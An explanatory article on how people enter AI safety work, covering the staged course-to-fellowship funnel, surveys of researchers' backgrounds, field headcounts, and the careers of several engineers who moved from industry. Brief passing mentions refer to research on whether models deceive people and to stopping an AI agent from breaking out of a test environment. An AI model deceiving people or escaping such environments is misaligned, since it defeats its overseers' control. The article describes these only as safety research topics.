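# Nonlinear, lateral and late-career routes into AI safety work

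## AI safety work and the staged model of entry

AI safety work is paid or funded work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes technical research, engineering, policy, and the operations that support them. *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that this young field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025.

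Programmes that recruit for AI safety work often describe entry as a funnel, in which a newcomer takes an introductory course, wins a place on a fellowship and then finds a job. Many people in the field took other routes. Some were already working as engineers or professors, some came from another profession, and some succeeded on their second attempt.

### What the work is and who pays for it

Technical research is either empirical or theoretical. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing AI models, for example to test whether a model can deceive people or to trace how it arrives at an answer. Theoretical researchers use mathematics and careful argument to reason about systems that do not exist yet. In his *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026), a guide for newcomers, Mikhail estimates that more than 80% of full-time safety researchers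 do empirical work. Rank also matters for entry. Research leads propose projects and manage teams, and the vast majority have a PhD, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. Contributors carry out the projects, and many are software engineers.

Engineering is hard to separate from research. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a set of conversations from the GPT-3 era, Buck Shlegeris of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research said he expected to hire two research engineers and one infrastructure specialist for every researcher.

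Policy work ranges from legal research and lobbying to writing the internal rules of an AI company. It depends more on location and formal requirements than research does. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which compiles about three years of posts on hiring, notes that jobs in American or European policy usually require living in or near Washington or Brussels, and that some government jobs require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

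Operations covers finance, contracts, hiring, events and programme management. Żurek separates "hard" operations such as accounting, where an organisation can hire an outsider, from "soft" operations such as programme management, where employers usually want someone who already knows the field. Fieldbuilding, the work of recruiting, training and connecting people who do safety work, is close to soft operations. Grantmaking is a much smaller occupation, with perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide.

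Employers in AI safety include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have their own safety teams, and universities such as Berkeley and Cambridge, which have research groups. The British and American governments each run an institute that works on AI security or standards. Nonprofits and training programmes rely on philanthropy, and Żurek thinks that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, likely supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money. Its "capacity building" team, which works to get more people into the field, gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to team member Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The team's grantees include 80,000 Hours and several of the courses and fellowships described below, so one foundation helps fund much of the path that newcomers are supposed to follow.

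### The staged funnel

A staged funnel is a model of entry in which everyone passes through the same stages in the same order, with fewer people remaining at each one. The process begins with finding these people. In 2023 Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or looked likely to, what had most influenced their careers. A quarter named a university group among their top four influences, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it supplied many of the field's early recruits.

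Mikhail's roadmap starts from that point and has four levels, with the goal of a full-time job as a technical safety researcher.

| Stage | Main example | Form | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | BlueDot Impact | Two courses, of five and six days | High; Mikhail knows of no exact rate |
| Skills training | ARENA | One month in person, or self-study | Anyone can use the online material |
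| Part-time fellowship | SPAR | Online and unpaid, about three months | About 20% for people who apply to three to five projects |
| Full-time fellowship | MATS | On site and paid, about three months | About 5% in summer 2026 |

A fellowship here is a fixed-term programme, usually paid, in which newcomers do safety work under supervision. MATS, one of the largest, pairs its fellows with research mentors.

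Career capital links the stages. It consists of the skills, credentials, contacts, reputation and savings that a person can carry into later work. A first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference is a good example, because every later selector can recognise it. In Mikhail's scheme, people need career capital to move from one programme to the next as well as to get the job. A BlueDot certificate helps an applicant almost everywhere else. ARENA teaches the programming and model internals that fellowship mentors assume people already know. The part-time fellowship should lead to a first publication, perhaps after several tries. That publication then helps with admission to the full-time fellowships, where Mikhail estimates from anecdote that the median person admitted already has a first-author paper at a top conference or something equivalent. Those who then produce strong results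 are ready for a research post. He expects the whole transition to take several months if all goes well and a year or more in the median case.

The narrowing at the top is severe. Anthropic's own fellowship took 32 people from over 2,000 applications in autumn 2025.

Mikhail's roadmap is advice, not official policy. A former MATS employee thanked him for it and admitted they had never had such a clear view of how to order the fellowships. A commenter on Chris Clay's *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025) recommended a different order: taking the introductory course, trying the competitive paid fellowships in case one makes an offer, and only then applying to the unpaid ones. Mikhail also makes an exception for machine-learning researchers with several publications, who he thinks should apply only to the top fellowships or go straight for jobs.

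Some careers do come close to the staged model. Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, helped to organise an effective altruism group during his physics PhD in Queensland, took an early introductory course and then joined the pilot round of MATS. Bergal also reports that two research institutes turned him down along the way and that he got his present job after sending a MATS organiser a document on how he would improve the programme, neither of which a roadmap would include.

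### Five assumptions

Few people who use the funnel would claim it literally describes every career, but planning around it requires five working assumptions.

1. There is one main entrance. People come in through the field's own courses, groups and events, so a map of those is a map of how people arrive. One commenter on *A visualization of some orgs in the AI safety pipeline* objected to exactly this, and called it misleading to map the pipeline by safety organisations alone.

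2. The stages come in a fixed order, and missing one makes the next harder. JJ Hepburn, who advised newcomers at AI Safety Support, described an academic version in the older interviews: an undergraduate degree, a master's in machine learning, then a PhD. Somebody who comes 53rd when there are 50 places loses the place and also the prestige that the next selector will look for.

3. Entrants are at the start of their careers. Mikhail writes for "early-career" researchers, and student groups are the recruiting channel that Żurek thinks works best. She finds nothing that brings in senior people on a similar scale.

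4. Progress runs in one direction, from course to fellowship to job. Sideways steps then look like waste. Clay went through more than 600 profiles of people from nine late-stage fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship, which did not strike him as very efficient.

5. Departure is loss. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. The remaining fifth count as people the field failed to keep, whatever they are learning elsewhere and whether or not they mean to come back.

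### Why programme managers use it

The best argument for the funnel is that it turns a vague worry about talent into numbers that people can act on. For example, *2022 AI alignment course*, a summary of BlueDot's own evaluation, reports that 450 people applied to the 2022 course, BlueDot accepted 342, and the course cost £440 per student. By 2024, according to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 123 of the graduates were working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. BlueDot gives that as 37% of the cohort. This figure is a conversion rate, the share of people at one stage who reach the next, and a manager who has one for every stage can see where people drop out.

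Counting can also show that a stage is missing altogether. Kairos, which runs SPAR, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 as fellows of any other kind. As an example of the result, 80,000 Hours reports that IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship but found only a few qualified candidates when it looked for someone to help run it. Without figures like these, the field's need for more people can look like one problem with one remedy.

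Funders have their own reason, which is that they can observe how many people took a course and where those people work now, but not a catastrophe that did not happen. Bergal says her team ran its 2020 and 2023 surveys partly to evaluate its own grants. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents included a programme or organisation the team was funding in their top four influences.

BlueDot acknowledged that, by its own estimate, only 20 of the 105 people who had newly taken up safety work would not have done so without the course. If £440 is the cost for each of the 342 students, the course cost about £150,000. That is roughly £1,400 per new safety worker if BlueDot takes credit for all 105, and £7,500 if it takes credit for only the 20. Both figures look cheap, but the second is about five times the first, entirely because of a judgement about what people would have done otherwise.

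A later and larger claim depends on the same judgement. BlueDot has now reached over 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 hold full-time safety jobs. 80,000 Hours argues that even if the courses made each of those 1,000 only 10% more likely to join the field, that would equal nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the actual effect. Bergal's 60% has a different weakness. Her team surveyed people who were already in the field or promising candidates for it, so the answers cannot show how many others went through the same programmes and did something else.

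*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an outside evaluation of 17 talent programmes, found that none published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it had rejected. Two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. So although the funnel is reasonably useful for finding a bottleneck, it is a poor way to decide who deserves credit for someone's career.

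### Routes outside the sequence

The staged model fits experienced people worst. A head of operations at an ordinary company who takes the same post at a safety nonprofit has made a lateral move, a change of field or function at roughly the same level of seniority. The introductory course might help such a person, but a junior research fellowship is irrelevant. Żurek writes that moving from business to a senior operations job in AI safety can take enormous effort, yet organisations cannot grow without these people. A few programmes have started to respond. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes a funded three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move, run by two residents of the Generator Residency, a new scheme for generalists. The residency's announcement, *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), says that existing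 incentives push junior generalists towards research too, even where it suits them badly.

Re-entry, which means returning to AI safety work or to trying to enter it after a period away, is just as hard to count. Rachel, one of the people in Bergal's career stories, took a semester off university to study AI safety, decided that research did not interest her and worked as a web developer for a while. A manager who checked on her at that point would have recorded her as having left the field, but she later founded The Curve, a conference that 80,000 Hours now lists among its examples of useful fieldbuilding.

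Six groups of people test the funnel in different places:

- engineers who moved from the machine-learning industry
- self-taught and independent researchers, who work without an employer
- professors who redirected their research
- people who switched after a capability shock, a sudden and visible advance in what AI systems can do that changes people's expectations
- experienced professionals from outside AI
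- people who left and returned, or who changed roles within the field

The same questions apply to each route: what the person brought to the field, what triggered the move, which stages they skipped, and who paid for the transition.

A person's existing skills and contacts can stand in for a stage, sometimes in ways no course planner would foresee. Aric, another person in Bergal's stories, had acted in film and television, which was part of why 80,000 Hours hired him when it began considering videos. He had also worked with the colleague who hired him, so contacts mattered as much as skill.

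Money is easy to overlook because a funnel diagram doesn't show how people support themselves. Mikhail points people who want to leave their jobs towards transition grants from Coefficient Giving and BlueDot. In the older interviews, Toon, who had run a defunct training project called RAISE, thought that newcomers needed mentoring and "a way to pay the bills in the meantime", and said he was unwilling to risk six months on getting nowhere. Richard, a funded researcher who had left the field, named money as the biggest barrier. Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for a training programme called AI Safety Camp, raised a risk that a grant does not remove, which is that a person who stops for a year to try safety research may find it hard to resume their old career. A surgeon or a senior engineer has much more to lose in this way than a student.

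## What surveys and interviews record about researchers' backgrounds

Nobody has surveyed everyone who works on AI safety, so there is no reliable figure for the share who entered by each route. The evidence consists of one set of interviews, several surveys of particular groups and a few headcounts. Most of it dates from before 2025, when the field was much smaller, so it is best read as a record of how people entered then.

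### Eleven interviews from about 2022

Around 2022, an interviewer asked eleven AI safety researchers how they had entered the field and which skills they had needed. All eleven had studied a STEM subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. Most had done some research as undergraduates, though often not on safety. Three had dropped out of a PhD, and almost all the others had finished one or were still working on it. All were at least familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community (a network centred on the forum LessWrong that discusses reasoning and the risks of AI), and most were active in one or the other.

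Seven of the eleven career histories also include a fellowship, internship or workshop for early-career researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in 2024.

People reached these programmes from very different places, which weakens the apparent support for the staged funnel. Stephen Casper followed the standard order fairly closely. He joined his university's effective altruism club, switched from biology to statistics and machine learning after reading about AI risk, interned at CHAI and began a PhD at MIT. Three others had worked in industry first: William Saunders at Google, Ondrej Bajgar at IBM, and John Wentworth as a data scientist.

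Several researchers were already well into a doctorate on another subject. Ramana Kumar was working on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should, when he joined a MIRI workshop. He met future collaborators there, and one of those collaborations won a grant. DeepMind was setting up its safety team at about that time, and then hired him in its second round. Ethan Perez started a PhD in machine learning because he had read that such research could do a lot of good. He moved towards safety during the PhD, particularly after reading a paper that proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other.

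In 2016, as an undergraduate, Alex Turner read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A year later, while doing a PhD in artificial intelligence on a topic unrelated to safety, he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that surpass human intelligence. It convinced him that AI safety was a big problem, and he began trying to find out whether he was suited to working on it.

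He taught himself a lot of mathematics from a MIRI research guide and made a deliberate effort to get to know people already in the field. In 2018 CHAI accepted him as an intern. His existing research had nothing to do with safety, so he changed both his topic and his supervisor. He was finishing his PhD at the time of the interview.

Turner went through something like the early stages of the funnel, studying the basics and then winning a competitive placement, but he did so during a doctorate he had begun for other reasons. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a more planned route. Marius was given a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university and went on to a master's and a PhD specifically to prepare for safety work. He later paused the PhD, joined MATS and founded Apollo, a safety organisation that tests AI models for deception. A survey that records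 only degrees would group the two men together and miss that only Marius chose his doctorate as preparation for safety work.

### Degrees and earlier employers

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, from 46% of those alumni. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40% and a PhD for 20%. The 20% excludes people partway through a PhD, so it leaves out a good deal of doctoral training. One respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic, and another had gone back to Imperial College London to turn an idea from the fellowship into a thesis.

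Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or control (preventing harm from systems that may not pursue those goals). Another 29%, about 21 people from a single fellowship, were doing alignment research independently.

MATS originally reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. It then removed two people who had not completed a programme in the right period and two who had answered late, and the figure fell to 1.4%, which is one person. Including the two late replies raises it to 4.1%. These figures rest on too few people to support a claim about how many alumni go into capabilities work.

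The free-text answers tell us more about what people had given up than a count of who has a safety job. One former machine-learning engineer thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another person had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

MATS ran another alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people from a wider range of cohorts replied. In its analysis, MATS (2026) warns that participation was voluntary and that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. The employment figures need even more caution, because the share working at AI safety organisations is between 50% and a little over 80% in the text but at least 83% in every cohort in the accompanying table. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the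 latest cohort at a frontier lab and 94% of them at a safety organisation, so the categories either overlap or contain errors. The answers about the fellowship itself are clearer. Respondents most often named better research or technical skills as a benefit (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30).

Many of Anthropic's early technical staff, by contrast, came from outside machine learning. Andy Jones, who worked there, counted 24 technical staff at about the time of the eleven interviews. Twelve had PhDs: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None was in machine learning, although the company had hired two people with machine learning PhDs by the time he wrote. Computer science graduates were the largest group among the other twelve, and one person had only a high-school equivalency certificate. Jones thought Anthropic was too unusual to represent the whole field, but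 that it reflected a shift towards experimental work.

Anthropic still describes itself in similar terms. On its recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it reports that about half of its technical staff had no earlier experience of machine learning and about half have PhDs. Both figures cover all technical staff, including the people who build and sell the company's products, so they are weak evidence about its safety teams.

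Counts of earlier employers are rarer and weaker. BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires* draws on 1,680 CVs of Anthropic engineers and finds that the largest previous employers were Google (405 people), Meta (273) and Amazon (197). SuanNi's *Anthropic’s Talent Profile* traces the data to a recruiter at Fonzi AI. The figures are therefore second-hand, and they are slightly inconsistent. OpenAI and DeepMind supposedly rank around fifth and sixth, but the list has Stripe and Apple in those places. The figures suggest that many of Anthropic's engineers came from large technology companies, but they do not show how many of those engineers work on safety.

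The share of people with doctorates shows how much the answer depends on whom one asks.

| Group | Share with a doctorate |
|---|---|
| Eleven interviewed researchers, about 2022 | Most had one or were working towards one |
| Early Anthropic technical staff, counted by Jones | 50% |
| Alumni of the first four MATS programmes, 2024 | 20% |
| Anthropic engineers, according to BestHub | 14% |

The last row and Anthropic's figure of "about half" may both be right, since a company can give researchers and engineers different job titles. Still, the evidence here could support almost any answer to whether safety work requires a PhD.

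### Surveys of the wider community

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, tried to describe alignment researchers in general. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report on about 125 people in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They found nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, and donated $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible reply as an incentive. Respondents' employers ranged from OpenAI and Anthropic to university groups and small nonprofits.

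The responses mainly cover age, gender and time in the field. Most respondents were under 30 and 84% were men. Only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, yet 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. In such a young field, people could apparently become leaders quickly, with little time to go through a long series of career stages.

The respondents' youth fits the funnel's assumption that entrants are at the start of their careers. But the sample would also skew young if older researchers spent less time on LessWrong, and the survey data are consistent with both explanations. More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary.

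In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people whom its staff and advisers already knew and considered promising, and 217 of those invited took part. They were interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the distant future and includes AI safety along with other causes. Of the respondents, 39% had a doctorate or were studying for one, 68% had studied a STEM subject, and 44% had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities. The comparable figure for top-15 undergraduates was about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey, which anyone in effective altruism could fill in.

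Much of that gap probably comes from the invitations. Advisers can recommend only people they have heard of, and they are more likely to have heard of Oxford or Stanford graduates if they move in the same circles.

The 2020 survey is more useful on how people came to this work. When respondents named their few largest influences, organisations received roughly 40% of the credit, specific people 30%, books and other writing 15%, and groups 10%. Funnel diagrams leave out helpful conversations, which together mattered almost as much as all the organisations. Eli Rose cautions in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the influences date from 2015 to 2018 and that the survey mainly collected success stories. It captured very little about people who started towards this work and then changed direction.

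Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey has similar limits. Only six of its 329 respondents put MATS among their top four influences, and only five named BlueDot's online AI safety course, though both programmes are now main stages of the funnel into the field. Bergal notes that the survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just beginning. She adds that some respondents came through organisations that do capacity-building themselves, and that people may have thought first of programmes her team funded because her team was asking.

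In early 2021, AI Safety Support surveyed people who were interested in AI safety but had not necessarily entered the field. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares their answers by occupation. When asked what would help them, the 89 respondents in industry were much more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and credentials than the 31 in academia. The academics mostly wanted reading lists and project ideas, and they worried less about funding, perhaps because a university was already paying them.

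The large majority of respondents from industry may reflect Rob Miles's YouTube audience more than the field of AI safety. One of the people behind the survey estimated that half of the replies came from viewers of his videos on the subject. Learning which group entered the field more often would require following up with the same 120 people.

### How many people work in the field

The AI safety field had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, according to a headcount from September 2025. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the equivalent in part-time work. For 2022, the same author estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

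The author used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many people at each one worked on safety. The 70 technical organisations had an estimated 645 FTEs working on safety, or 620 excluding organisations that had closed, and the 45 non-technical organisations had 489.

A researcher at CHAI objected that this measures the number of people at AI safety organisations. Many people do safety work in ordinary university departments or companies that don't describe themselves that way, and the author agreed. The researcher also pointed out that the list included too few Chinese groups and gave CHAI 10 FTEs when the true figure was nearer 18. The list has entries for only two independent researchers, whereas the MATS survey found about 21 among the alumni of one fellowship.

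The list also overcounts some organizations. It gives 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most serious risks. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one entry and 40 in the other. The CHAI researcher expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, which seems likely given how many kinds of worker are missing.

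The growth since 2022 is harder to judge than the total. Non-technical work appears to have grown fivefold in three years, but 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs are at organisations that already existed in 2022. Some of those organisations certainly expanded, while others may have been missing from the earlier list.

Research papers give some idea of who is missing. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts AI safety papers at major conferences, which rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. About 97% of them appeared at mainstream venues rather than at specialist conferences on AI ethics. The 600 full-time researchers probably did not write all of these papers, especially as many of them publish elsewhere or not at all. The most common publication among MATS alumni was a LessWrong post.

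*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) searched conference papers for keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, and ended up with 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Slightly under half of the papers were purely about safety, and about as many were purely about ethics. Most of the authors are surely not full-time safety researchers, and someone who helped with a single paper counts as much as someone who has worked on nothing else for ten years. But this count includes people who matter to a study of unusual routes and whom the other count probably misses, such as a computer science professor who writes two safety papers a year while holding an ordinary chair.

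### Survivorship bias

The eleven interviews are subject to survivorship bias, as the interviewer acknowledged, because they included only people who had succeeded. Seven of the eleven had attended a programme at MIRI, CHAI or FHI, but this does not show that attending one made success more likely.

Suppose that 100 people take a programme and 20 of them become researchers, while 1,000 people try without it and 20 of them succeed. A survey of the 40 researchers would find that half had taken the programme, so the two routes would look equally good. But 20% of the people who took the programme succeeded, compared with 2% of those who didn't. The survey would not show this difference unless it also included the 1,060 people who failed. Even then, the programme might have made little difference, since it could have selected people who would have succeeded anyway.

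Missing replies also make the share of alumni working on alignment uncertain. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the early MATS alumni, there were about 157 alumni in total. Of the respondents, 56 were working on alignment, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if no nonrespondents were doing so, to 90%, if all of them were. The 2024 survey alone isn't enough to determine the share, but it is probably towards the upper end, given that MATS later reported 80% for all its pre-2025 alumni.

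How researchers find respondents affects which routes into the field they record. Berg and colleagues recruited through LessWrong, and Open Philanthropy recruited through its own contacts, so both were most likely to reach people with ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community. Somebody who came to safety through an engineering job and has never read LessWrong had little chance of appearing in either sample. A high share of people from those communities in such a sample is therefore weak evidence of a high share in the field.

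A survey of MATS alumni cannot show how many people entered safety work without going through MATS, however good the response rate, because every respondent has been through it. Measuring that would require sampling from everyone now doing safety work and asking which programmes each person had attended.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay profiles 647 fellowship alumni and finds that only 12.4% had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand. Clay concludes that these programmes mostly recruit people who had not come through other fellowships. The true share with an earlier fellowship may be higher, because people are less likely to list a minor programme on LinkedIn once they have a prestigious one. Even so, many people seem to skip the earlier fellowships and go straight into a prestigious one.

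Slightly more than half of the people in AI safety may have entered without any of the nine fellowships that Clay covered, but the true share could be well above or well below half. The estimate uses Clay's rough figure that 80% of fellowship alumni now work in AI safety, which would be about 518 of the 647, and a headcount of 1,100 for the field. Clay's data omit alumni who did not mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which makes the number of outsiders look too large, while the headcount omits most independent researchers and many academics, which makes it look too small. Nobody knows the size of either error.

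## Engineers who moved from the machine-learning industry

Engineers can often skip most of the staged funnel, because safety teams need people who can build and debug large systems and can teach them the rest on the job. 80,000 Hours advises strong software engineers to apply for contributor jobs in empirical research straight away, even without a background in machine learning. It also reports two rough tests from employers, neither of which requires a safety course. Google DeepMind's safety team would probably interview an engineer who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could spend a few weeks on a major machine-learning library and add a complex feature or fix a very serious bug.

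Of the four engineers described below, only William Saunders and Ondrej Bajgar worked in industry before they turned to safety. Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler gave up PhDs and became engineers at OpenAI. All four succeeded, so survivorship bias applies here too.

### Two PhD students who went to OpenAI

*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview with Olsson and Ziegler, gives the fullest account of both moves. Olsson had studied computer science and brain science at MIT, then started a PhD at New York University on computational models of human vision. She found the work solitary and slow. By spring 2016 she wanted to go back to software, and expected to end up doing data science at a company she didn't care about.

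Instead she wrote to Greg Brockman, an acquaintance from MIT who had recently co-founded OpenAI, and asked whether he had any jobs. OpenAI gave her a trial, and she spent her afternoons and evenings building a programming interface for one of its tools. The trial went well, and she moved to San Francisco before she had a firm offer.

Safety was only a small part of Olsson's reason for going. Deep learning was on the rise and offered prestige and high pay, and some of her friends were worried about the long-term effects of AI, so she wanted to see what the fuss was about. She became more worried after she arrived and realised how few people were thinking seriously about the long term. The staged funnel assumes that people become concerned through a course and take a job later, but Olsson took the job first.

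Her early projects at OpenAI were not safety research either. She worked on Universe, an attempt to turn any computer game into a training environment for AI, and then on a system that learned to play Dota 2. She helped build that system's evaluation, which measured progress by having older and newer versions of the AI play each other. She then joined a team at Google Brain that studied adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that cause an AI system to mislabel them. She later moved to Anthropic.

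Her ability to pick up unfamiliar code quickly carried over best, and it let her join colleagues' projects shortly before a deadline. Choosing a research direction and leading it alone was harder, and in 2018 she was still learning to do it. She also attributed a lot to luck. If she had left her PhD in a different year, OpenAI might not have been hiring people like her.

Ziegler came to AI safety through effective altruism while studying computer science at MIT. His undergraduate research was in formal verification, and he helped prove that a file system would never lose data. Stanford admitted him to a machine-learning PhD although he had almost no experience in the subject, and he went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no research idea of his own that he thought would make much difference. He had also just had a medical scare from a genetic test, which turned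 out to be a false alarm.

After a couple of months off, Ziegler decided to become a research engineer and applied to OpenAI and MIRI. Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, suggested that he focus on deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for good results. He worked from a list of about 50 key papers that Josh Achiam, a researcher on the team, had put together. For six weeks, Ziegler and a housemate read one or two a day and tried to reproduce a handful. He sometimes spent 12 hours a day writing and debugging code.

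Reproducing the papers taught him things the papers had left out. For one standard algorithm, he and his housemate could not get close to OpenAI's scores until they compared their code with OpenAI's public version. The two programs prepared the images from Atari games differently, and this mattered more than the bugs he and his housemate had fixed.

Both organisations offered him a job. He chose OpenAI and became the first research engineer on its safety team, where he turned other researchers' ideas for training AI with human feedback into working experiments. His general programming ability carried over, but reinforcement learning and its software were new to him. He needed less mathematics than outsiders often expect: basic probability, linear algebra and enough calculus to work with gradients, which show how to adjust a network to reduce its errors.

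Wiblin and Harris make Ziegler's route sound easier than it was by comparing his six weeks of preparation with the six years his PhD might have taken. He already had a computer science degree from MIT, some research experience and a place at Stanford, and the leader of the team he wanted to join had told him what to study. He could also afford to spend months without a job, which he acknowledged was a privilege.

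Olsson guessed that most software engineers could make a similar move, and thought finding the time to retrain was one of the main obstacles. She may well be right about their ability, but she was speaking in 2018, when far fewer people wanted these jobs.

Her advice on preparation is less dated. She suggested that people write down what they plan to study and show it to somebody who does the job, who will often say that half or more of it is unnecessary. Engineers who can't quit their jobs to study could ask their current employer for machine-learning work instead.

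### Two engineers who came from industry

William Saunders read a lot of rationalist and effective altruist writing as a student. He has a master's degree in computer science from the University of Waterloo, according to his staff profile at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The degree had little to do with safety but let him learn about machine learning, and he learned more during a year and a half at Google.

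Saunders started working directly on safety only after this, with MIRI's summer fellowship and an internship at FHI. He began a PhD in machine learning but left before writing a thesis. He then worked at Ought, a San Francisco Bay Area organisation that tested whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. Ziegler had recommended Ought in 2018 because its experiments would help OpenAI's safety team decide what to do next. So when Saunders joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2021, he had already worked on closely related problems.

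In an account of his time at OpenAI, Saunders says he worked on language models that point out mistakes made by other language models. He then developed a way to make a language model explain a model's features, which are the patterns it has learned to represent. OpenAI promoted him to manage four people, and their work led to a free tool for inspecting language models. He already had programming and machine learning skills from Google, but at OpenAI he probably had to learn how to study the inside of a language model and manage a team.

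He resigned in February 2024 and went to METR, which he has since left.

Ondrej Bajgar studied mathematics and became convinced that AI was important by reading a long article on the blog *Wait But Why*. He taught himself machine learning, though not safety, and got a job at IBM Watson working on software that understands text. Through the job he attended the large AI conferences, where he gradually came to worry that the field was moving fast and paying little attention to long-term effects. He joined FHI's research scholars programme and two years later started a PhD in machine learning at Oxford, which he was still doing in about 2022.

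Bajgar could already do machine learning when he arrived at FHI, but he presumably lacked knowledge of safety research. He also took the usual steps in nearly the reverse order, with a job first, then a fellowship, and a doctorate last.

Three of the four now seem to be at Anthropic. In a recent forum discussion, someone involved in hiring at METR listed 30 people at Anthropic who had several years' experience of technical safety work elsewhere, including Olsson, Ziegler and Saunders. The person wrote the list from memory and warned that about two of the names were probably wrong. Most of the people on it had worked on safety at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so experienced safety staff apparently move between a small number of employers.

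### Transfers inside AI companies

An engineer who already works at an AI company can move into safety work without changing employers. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the leading AI companies treat safety research and implementation as separate jobs. Researchers explore and test new ideas, and implementation engineers make those ideas work in the company's products.

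When researchers find a training method that makes a model give fewer harmful answers, the engineers who add it to a product also have to make sure that the model doesn't get worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. They need to know the company's own systems and have the skills of a senior software engineer, which usually take years in industry to develop. Nobody can learn this work outside a leading AI company, so the companies rely heavily on engineers they already employ.

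Olsson described a different kind of engineering in 2018. She said good research code is quick to write and easy to read, and doesn't need exhaustive tests. Tom Brown, one of the most successful research engineers she knew, had previously built web startups, where speed mattered most. An engineer with his background might do well in safety research but have more to learn before taking an implementation job, where code has to meet production standards.

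MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions and does not estimate how many engineers move into safety work within AI companies. Its interviewees included people from government, think tanks and nonprofits, so only some of them could have known how AI companies hire from within. The route may be more common than it looks, because fellowship records and community surveys would mostly miss an engineer who changes teams.

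In August 2026, after that year's security incidents, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that about 150 of its product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. If they all counted as AI safety workers, they would equal about a quarter of the field's technical headcount in 2025.

Many engineers in security, reliability and privacy jobs probably should not count as AI safety workers. Some security work clearly helps prevent serious harm from advanced AI. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Closing a gap like that is safety work, and so is stopping an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment. But reliability work often means keeping a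 service running, and privacy work mostly protects customers' data. These jobs are worthwhile, but any large software company needs them, whether or not it builds dangerous AI.

The 150 engineers also differ from Olsson and the others in that their employer reassigned them. Some may stay in security for the rest of their careers, while others may go back to building products when the company's priorities change.

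### Whether to work on capabilities first

Some engineers could get a job making AI systems more capable sooner than one making them safer. People in the field disagree about whether these engineers should take the capabilities job and plan to switch to safety later.

The best argument for working in the machine-learning industry before moving to AI safety is that engineers would learn a lot there. 80,000 Hours thinks the best way to become a good machine-learning engineer is to work as one, and that the leading AI companies are probably the best places to do it. Olsson's career supports this, since she worked on game-playing AI before she worked on the reliability of AI systems. Internal hiring strengthens the case, because someone who wants to implement safety measures at a particular company may have to work there first.

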